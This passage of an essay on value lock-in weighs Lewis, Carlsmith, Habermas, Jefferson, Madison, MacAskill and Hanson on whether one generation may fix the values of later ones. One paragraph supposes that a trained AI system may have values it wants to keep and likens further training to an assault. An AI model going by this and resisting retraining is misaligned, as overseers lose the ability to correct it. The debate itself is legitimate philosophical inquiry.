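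This is an alternative to both the Tao and whim, but it doesn't end the regress. Suppose the man learns that chocolate will shorten his life by a month, and that he loves it because his grandmother used to share it with him. No further fact about chocolate will settle how he should weigh a month of life against that memory. Another man with the same knowledge and different priorities could reasonably choose differently.

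Jordan's advice helps most when someone has decent motives and poor information. A torturer who fully understood himself might only become better at torture. Jordan hopes that people will be less eager to dominate each other once they see the desire as a leftover from ancient competition over rank. That may happen, but many people know why they evolved a taste for sugar and still eat it. Jordan also deliberately leaves aside Lewis's case of a small group that uses the technology on everyone else. Self-knowledge is least useful there, because knowing what you want doesn't justify making later generations want it.

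### Teaching and conditioning

Lewis gives the example of a Roman father who tells his son that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country. If the father believes this, he is passing on a standard that also applies to him, as an old bird teaches a young one to fly. If he doesn't believe it and merely finds brave sons useful, he treats the boy as a poultry-keeper treats chickens. Carlsmith examines this contrast first assuming that moral realism is true, and then assuming that it is false.

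If there are objective facts about value, Conditioners who deny them may choose badly, perhaps out of selfishness, or because they keep a fragment of morality and lose its spirit. Even if they choose well, they will act on what they regard as mere preferences, and Carlsmith expects Lewis would still call them tyrants. Carlsmith takes the risk of error seriously and wants people to be able to recognise moral truth if it exists, but he doesn't think being right would justify forcing morality on anyone. A moral realist can refuse to rewire people's brains to make them good, just as a Christian can refuse to support inquisitions.

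This creates a problem for Lewis, whose contrast depends on what the father believes. A sincere father could give his son a drug that made the belief permanent. If the belief is false, the father's sincerity does not help a son who dies for it. How the father teaches and whether the son can later argue back matter at least as much as what the father believes.

If there are no objective facts about value, Lewis offers almost no advice. Carlsmith complains that Lewis tries to frighten readers into believing in such facts. If we would all be tyrants without objective values, that is a reason to hope they exist, but not evidence that they do. By the same reasoning, ordinary parents would be tyrants too, since a Roman father who taught his son to distrust patriotic poetry would also be acting on his own preferences.

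A two-year-old has no settled view on sharing, so parents can't easily limit themselves to influencing the child in ways the child would endorse. Carlsmith imagines a parent who worries that the child might really be a follower of Ayn Rand, the novelist who praised selfishness, and would despise lessons in charity. He thinks there may be no fact yet about what such a child really values. Adults are partly unformed too, and their friends, lovers and favourite artists keep changing them, so if all such influence is tyranny, almost nobody could avoid being a tyrant.

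### When influence is not tyranny

Carlsmith's own account starts from the difference between creating someone and altering someone who already exists. He imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who cares only about making paperclips. You can divert it to a button that will create Bob, who loves joy and beauty and will be glad to exist. Diverting the boulder does nothing to Alice, because she never exists. If she already existed and you broke into her house at night to make her brain more like Bob's, you would be acting against her wishes.

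Suppose Bob has a machine that can make either paperclips or joy, and his creator has correctly predicted that he will choose joy. Lewis's view implies that Bob is a slave, because someone else chose his values. Carlsmith disagrees. Bob can think for as long as he likes, nobody is threatening him, and he chooses joy because he loves it. Similarly, if you learned tonight that a powerful being had created you to pursue your present goals, you would be as free as ever to quit your job tomorrow. This view is *compatibilism*, which holds that a choice can be free even if earlier causes fully explain it.

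This is a good reply to Lewis's claim that people become weaker when their ancestors choose their values. It does not justify lock-in, and Carlsmith doesn't claim it does. He imagines a dictator who fills the future with happy, loyal copies of himself. Most of us would object even if each copy were as free as Bob.

For people who already exist, Carlsmith thinks it matters whether they consent, understand what they are agreeing to, and can refuse. The method also matters, since he is happy for others to try to change his mind with thought experiments but not by editing his brain.

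An emergency can justify permanently changing someone's values. Suppose a Nazi is about to kill five children, and you can stop him only with a dart that will permanently make him kind. Carlsmith thinks you may fire it because of the murders he is about to commit, but that you may not fire it at a law-abiding neighbour who stacks boxes of paperclips in her garden, however odd her values are.

This distinction is awkward for AI developers who say they are creating Bob. Training changes a system repeatedly, and at some point the system may have values it wants to keep. If such a system matters morally, further training could resemble breaking into Alice's house.

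Creating new beings can go wrong as well. They may resent the values they received, or their creators may fail to give them the resources and rights they are owed. The creators may also discover, after more thought, that they do not endorse the values they chose. Carlsmith concludes that our civilisation should become much wiser before it makes any irrevocable choice, and should make such choices fairly and inclusively.

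He doesn't think refusing to choose is always better. It would leave future values to natural selection, accidents, and anyone still trying to influence them. Accidents don't oppress people as a dictator does, which counts in their favour, but smallpox and dementia also arose naturally.

### Habermas on designed children

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas would consider more than whether Bob was happy. He objects to parents choosing genes for a child's talents or character, and *Autonomy, Natality and Freedom* (2015) finds two arguments against this in his work.

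Habermas argues that a girl whose parents expect her to play the violin, and push her to do it, can argue with them, and as an adult she can rethink how they raised her. But if they chose her genes for musical talent, she cannot argue with their plan, because it is built into her body. He accepts that she may gladly make the plan her own, but he worries about the "dissonant cases" in which she wants something else.

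The other argument is about how a designed person sees herself. Upbringing forms much of who we are, but Habermas thinks we can see each of us as the author of our own life only because we began as something nobody chose. He adds that ordinary children grow up to be their parents' equals, while a designed person can never change places with her designer. He would allow genetic treatment for severe disease, because we can assume that the patient would agree.

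Critics often accuse Habermas of assuming that genes determine who we become. Wienmeister (2022), in *Rereading Habermas in Times of CRISPR-cas*, replies that these critics misread his argument as being about empirical conditions and about means and ends.

*Autonomy, Natality and Freedom* has stronger objections. If we need an unchosen genome to see ourselves as authors of our lives, curing a disease before birth should also threaten that view of ourselves, since it replaces chance with choice. A mother's diet affects her baby before birth too, and nobody thinks this prevents the child from leading its own life. Some traits, such as a good memory, are useful in nearly any life, so parents can choose them without choosing a career for the child. Habermas replies that parents can't be sure a good memory will help, because being unable to forget can be a curse, but they can't be sure that bedtime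 stories will do good either.

The point about useful traits is much weaker for values. A good memory is useful in almost any kind of life, but a love of obedience suits only some. Full control over values would also remove the dissonant cases. If the girl's parents gave her a passion for the violin as well as the talent, she would never wish she were doing something else. Habermas's argument about expectations would then be weakest where the design was most thorough. His argument about equality is stronger here because it doesn't depend on anyone feeling frustrated.

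Bostrom, quoted in *Autonomy, Natality and Freedom*, replies that our descendants will have better technology than we do and could undo our designs. But a designed child would have to wait years to be old enough to consent to a reversal, and might not dare to ask for one if their parents had spent a lot of money on the change. People whose values were designed might also never want to undo the design.

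### Would the designed person have any complaint?

Defenders of design can also borrow an argument from Derek Parfit. Suppose a woman has two embryos and implants the one more likely to grow up obedient. Her son can't say that she harmed him, because otherwise he would not have existed. If his life is worth living, it is hard to name anyone she has made worse off. Philosophers call this the *non-identity problem*.

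Editing a single embryo seems different, because the same child might have existed without the edit. *Human germline genome editing* (2021) explains that bioethicists have mostly assumed that editing benefits or harms a particular person, and it challenges this assumption.

Over many generations, the method hardly matters. A policy that changes how people live also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few centuries nearly everyone will be someone who would not have existed under a different policy. If the people of Lewis's thirtieth century fixed all later values, nobody in the fortieth could complain of being personally worse off.

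However, this reasoning would excuse almost anything. Founders who left behind a poisoned planet, or bred a class of contented servants, could also say that their descendants owed them their existence. Most of us think these founders would have done wrong, so a choice can be wrong even if it makes no particular person worse off. Carlsmith relies on the difference between creating Bob and altering Alice, but admits that it is hard to build a consistent ethics on it. Parfit's argument answers the complaint that lock-in harms the people whose values it fixes, but not the complaints that the founders might choose badly or had no right to decide for everyone.

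### Can the dead bind the living?

People argued about that right long before anyone could edit a gene. In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of September 1789, Jefferson claimed that no generation may bind the next. He wrote that the earth belongs "in usufruct" to the living, meaning that they may use it and enjoy what it produces, but lose all power over it when they die.

Jefferson calculated how long a law could last. Using a French table of deaths, he worked out that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and eight months. After that, most of the people who could have agreed to the law would be gone. He concluded that every constitution and law expires after 19 years, and that no nation can validly take on a debt for longer.

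Jefferson thought it was not enough that the living can repeal any law they dislike, because factions, bribery and unequal representation can stop a majority from getting its way. Suppose the two houses of a legislature disagree about whether to keep an old law. The law stays in force indefinitely if both houses must agree to repeal it, but expires if both must agree to renew it.

In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, from February 1790, Madison replied that a government remade so often would lose the respect that comes with age, and that the country might have no government between one constitution and the next. Property would lose value as the expiry date approached. He also thought that the living owe something to the dead, because the living benefit from earlier improvements to the land, and a debt taken on to repel an invasion protects people not yet born. In his view, a generation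 may pass on burdens as long as they don't exceed the benefits it passes on.

Madison's deepest objection to letting a majority of the living decide, as Jefferson wanted, was that no law of nature allows a majority to bind a minority. People must first have agreed to majority rule, and in theory that agreement had to be unanimous. If nobody could inherit the agreement, all young people would have to consent expressly on reaching adulthood before any vote could bind them. Madison's solution was *tacit assent*, which means assuming that people accept existing laws unless they object.

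Madison was right that no generation can start from nothing. But tacit assent is meaningful only if people are capable of objecting, and founders with full control could make their descendants incapable of it. Jefferson's expiry dates would fail for the same reason. Descendants who had been made to love the constitution could renew it 52 times in a thousand years without once considering an alternative. Both men assumed that each generation forms at least some of its own opinions.

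### Keeping the future open

Perhaps one generation can give later ones time to work out their values for themselves. MacAskill and Toby Ord have proposed a *long reflection*, a stable period in which people are safe from catastrophe and debate what the best society would be. MacAskill wrote in *What We Owe the Future* that it could be worth spending many centuries on this before anyone fixes values or spreads to the stars. Hanson quotes the passage in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review on his blog Overcoming Bias. MacAskill also favoured free speech, political experiments, and international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous.

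He now uses a broader term, *viatopia*. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines it as a stage at which society is heading for one of the best possible futures, even if nobody yet knows what that future is. A viatopia would have what is useful for almost any goal, such as wealth, scientific knowledge and a very low risk of catastrophe, much as a good education helps a teenager who has no career plans. It would also keep many futures possible, help better arguments win, and be stable enough that nobody could easily overturn these arrangements. The long reflection is one form it could take.

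MacAskill prefers this to designing a perfect society, because many past utopias now look appalling. He also thinks it better than just solving the most urgent problems one by one, which gives little guidance when the solutions conflict. For example, faster progress in AI might cure diseases sooner but leave less time to become wiser and more secure.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition*, proposed in 2004, would have a very capable AI system do much of the reflecting. The system would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and it would act where these wishes agreed. If, after this idealised reflection, nearly everyone would want to prevent torture but people would be evenly divided over whether to abolish grief, the system would prevent torture and leave grief alone. Yudkowsky wanted to stop a few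 programmers from imposing their own morality on everyone.

Carlsmith says the programmers still resemble Lewis's Conditioners, because they would be setting up a process that passes their influence to whoever is alive now. The extrapolation might also go badly wrong. Carlsmith notes that turning a baby directly into a superintelligence could produce a grotesque exaggeration of its desire for its mother and its toys. Adults might have a similar problem, since they are partly unformed too. In a long reflection, people would at least live through their own changes of mind and could object along the way. But somebody would have to restrain, perhaps for centuries, everyone who didn't want to wait.

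### Who would guard a long reflection?

Hanson thinks this guardian is the danger, because a central power that could keep the world stable and limit competition between nations could also fix its own values. He complains that MacAskill does not consider this risk. Hanson suspects that many people who want such limits believe they already know the best values and fear those values would lose in open competition. He credits MacAskill with more humility, but doubts that expert deliberation has done much to change values so far.

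Hanson also thinks MacAskill makes lock-in sound too easy. MacAskill emphasised that AI systems and copied minds could live forever, but firms, cities and nations can also last indefinitely, and their values often change a great deal. Hanson thinks a permanent takeover would require one AI system to leave the rest of the world behind very quickly, which he considers unlikely. He is right that immortality alone does not keep values stable, but Finnveden and colleagues' design also uses error correction and resets the stored minds.

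The worry about central power is harder to answer, and the answer depends on how two risks compare. Suppose the guardian of a long reflection has a 10% chance each century of making its own rule permanent, while without a guardian there is a 5% chance each century that competition or a takeover will permanently settle the world's values. Over ten centuries, the probability of lock-in is about 65% with the guardian and 40% without it, so the guardian makes things worse. If the two figures were swapped, it would make things better. Nobody has good estimates of either risk, but the cumulative chance of lock-in grows with time in both cases, which is a reason to make the reflection no longer than necessary.

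In his book, MacAskill recognises what he calls the *lock-in paradox*: we need to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. His later essay adds that the world might agree only to a minimal set of norms and still slide into a much deeper lock-in. The short, renewable pauses he suggests there reduce this danger because, like Jefferson's laws, they end unless somebody extends them.

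### A permanent rule against permanence

Suppose a society's only permanent rule is that people must always be able to change their values. This rule fixes very little, although it may seem contradictory because it is itself a fixed value. On the earlier obedience scale of whole numbers from 0 to 10, a ruler who permanently sets everyone at 10 removes ten of the eleven possibilities. The rule forbids only the removal of possibilities, so all eleven stay open.

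In a society with no permanent rules, a bare majority could vote to abolish all later votes, or to raise children who can never doubt what they have learned. Even a small risk of this in each generation adds up over time, so the society could eventually become unable to change anything.

Taken strictly, the rule would prevent our descendants from permanently abolishing slavery, because they would have to keep open the option of bringing it back. An exception for slavery is easy to defend, since enslaved people have no say in what their society decides. But whoever decides which exceptions to allow gains some control over what later generations may choose.

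If the rule protects only the legal power to change, founders could also obey it and still defeat its purpose by designing people who will never want to use that power. To prevent this, each generation would have to pass on some willingness to reconsider, along with knowledge of the alternatives. This would require deliberately influencing children's minds, which Lewis distrusted unless the teachers were bound by the Tao. Carlsmith's argument about Bob eases that concern, because a woman whose parents made her open-minded is no less free than one who is open-minded by luck.

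None of these writers drew up a list of what they would let one generation fix, but their arguments suggest the following.

| Writer | Could accept fixing | Would refuse to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis | A traditional morality that also binds the rulers | Any morality that the rulers invent |
| Jefferson | Laws and debts that expire within 19 years | Anything perpetual |
| Madison | A way of making decisions, and debts that benefit later people | Burdens greater than the benefits |
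| Habermas | Protection from severe inherited disease | A child's talents or character |
| Carlsmith | Limits on violence and coercion | The values of peaceful people |
| MacAskill | Institutions that protect reflection | A detailed plan for an ideal society |
| Hanson | Room for societies to compete and experiment | Central control over values |

They could probably all accept a rule that no generation may destroy its successors' ability to disagree with it, but they would still argue about enforcement. Hanson would distrust any authority strong enough to enforce the rule everywhere, while MacAskill would expect competition to defeat the rule if no such authority existed.

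Delay might achieve some of the same protection with less central power. Suppose any irreversible change needs the approval of three generations in a row. If each generation has an independent 1% chance of approving a particular bad idea, the chance that the idea succeeds within a hundred generations falls from 63%, when one approval is enough, to about 0.01%. By Jefferson's reasoning, the votes should be at least far enough apart for most of the earlier voters to have died. People live longer now, so the gap would have to be more than his 19 years.

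This works only if the votes are independent. El Salvador's two-legislature rule was little protection once the president's allies controlled both legislatures. A generation that could design its children would need to win only the first vote, because it could make the next voters agree. So the rule would also have to stop parents from fixing their children's opinion of an irreversible change before the children had voted, though parents could still teach them their own opinion and the reasons for it. Parents who were certain they were right would find this hard to accept.
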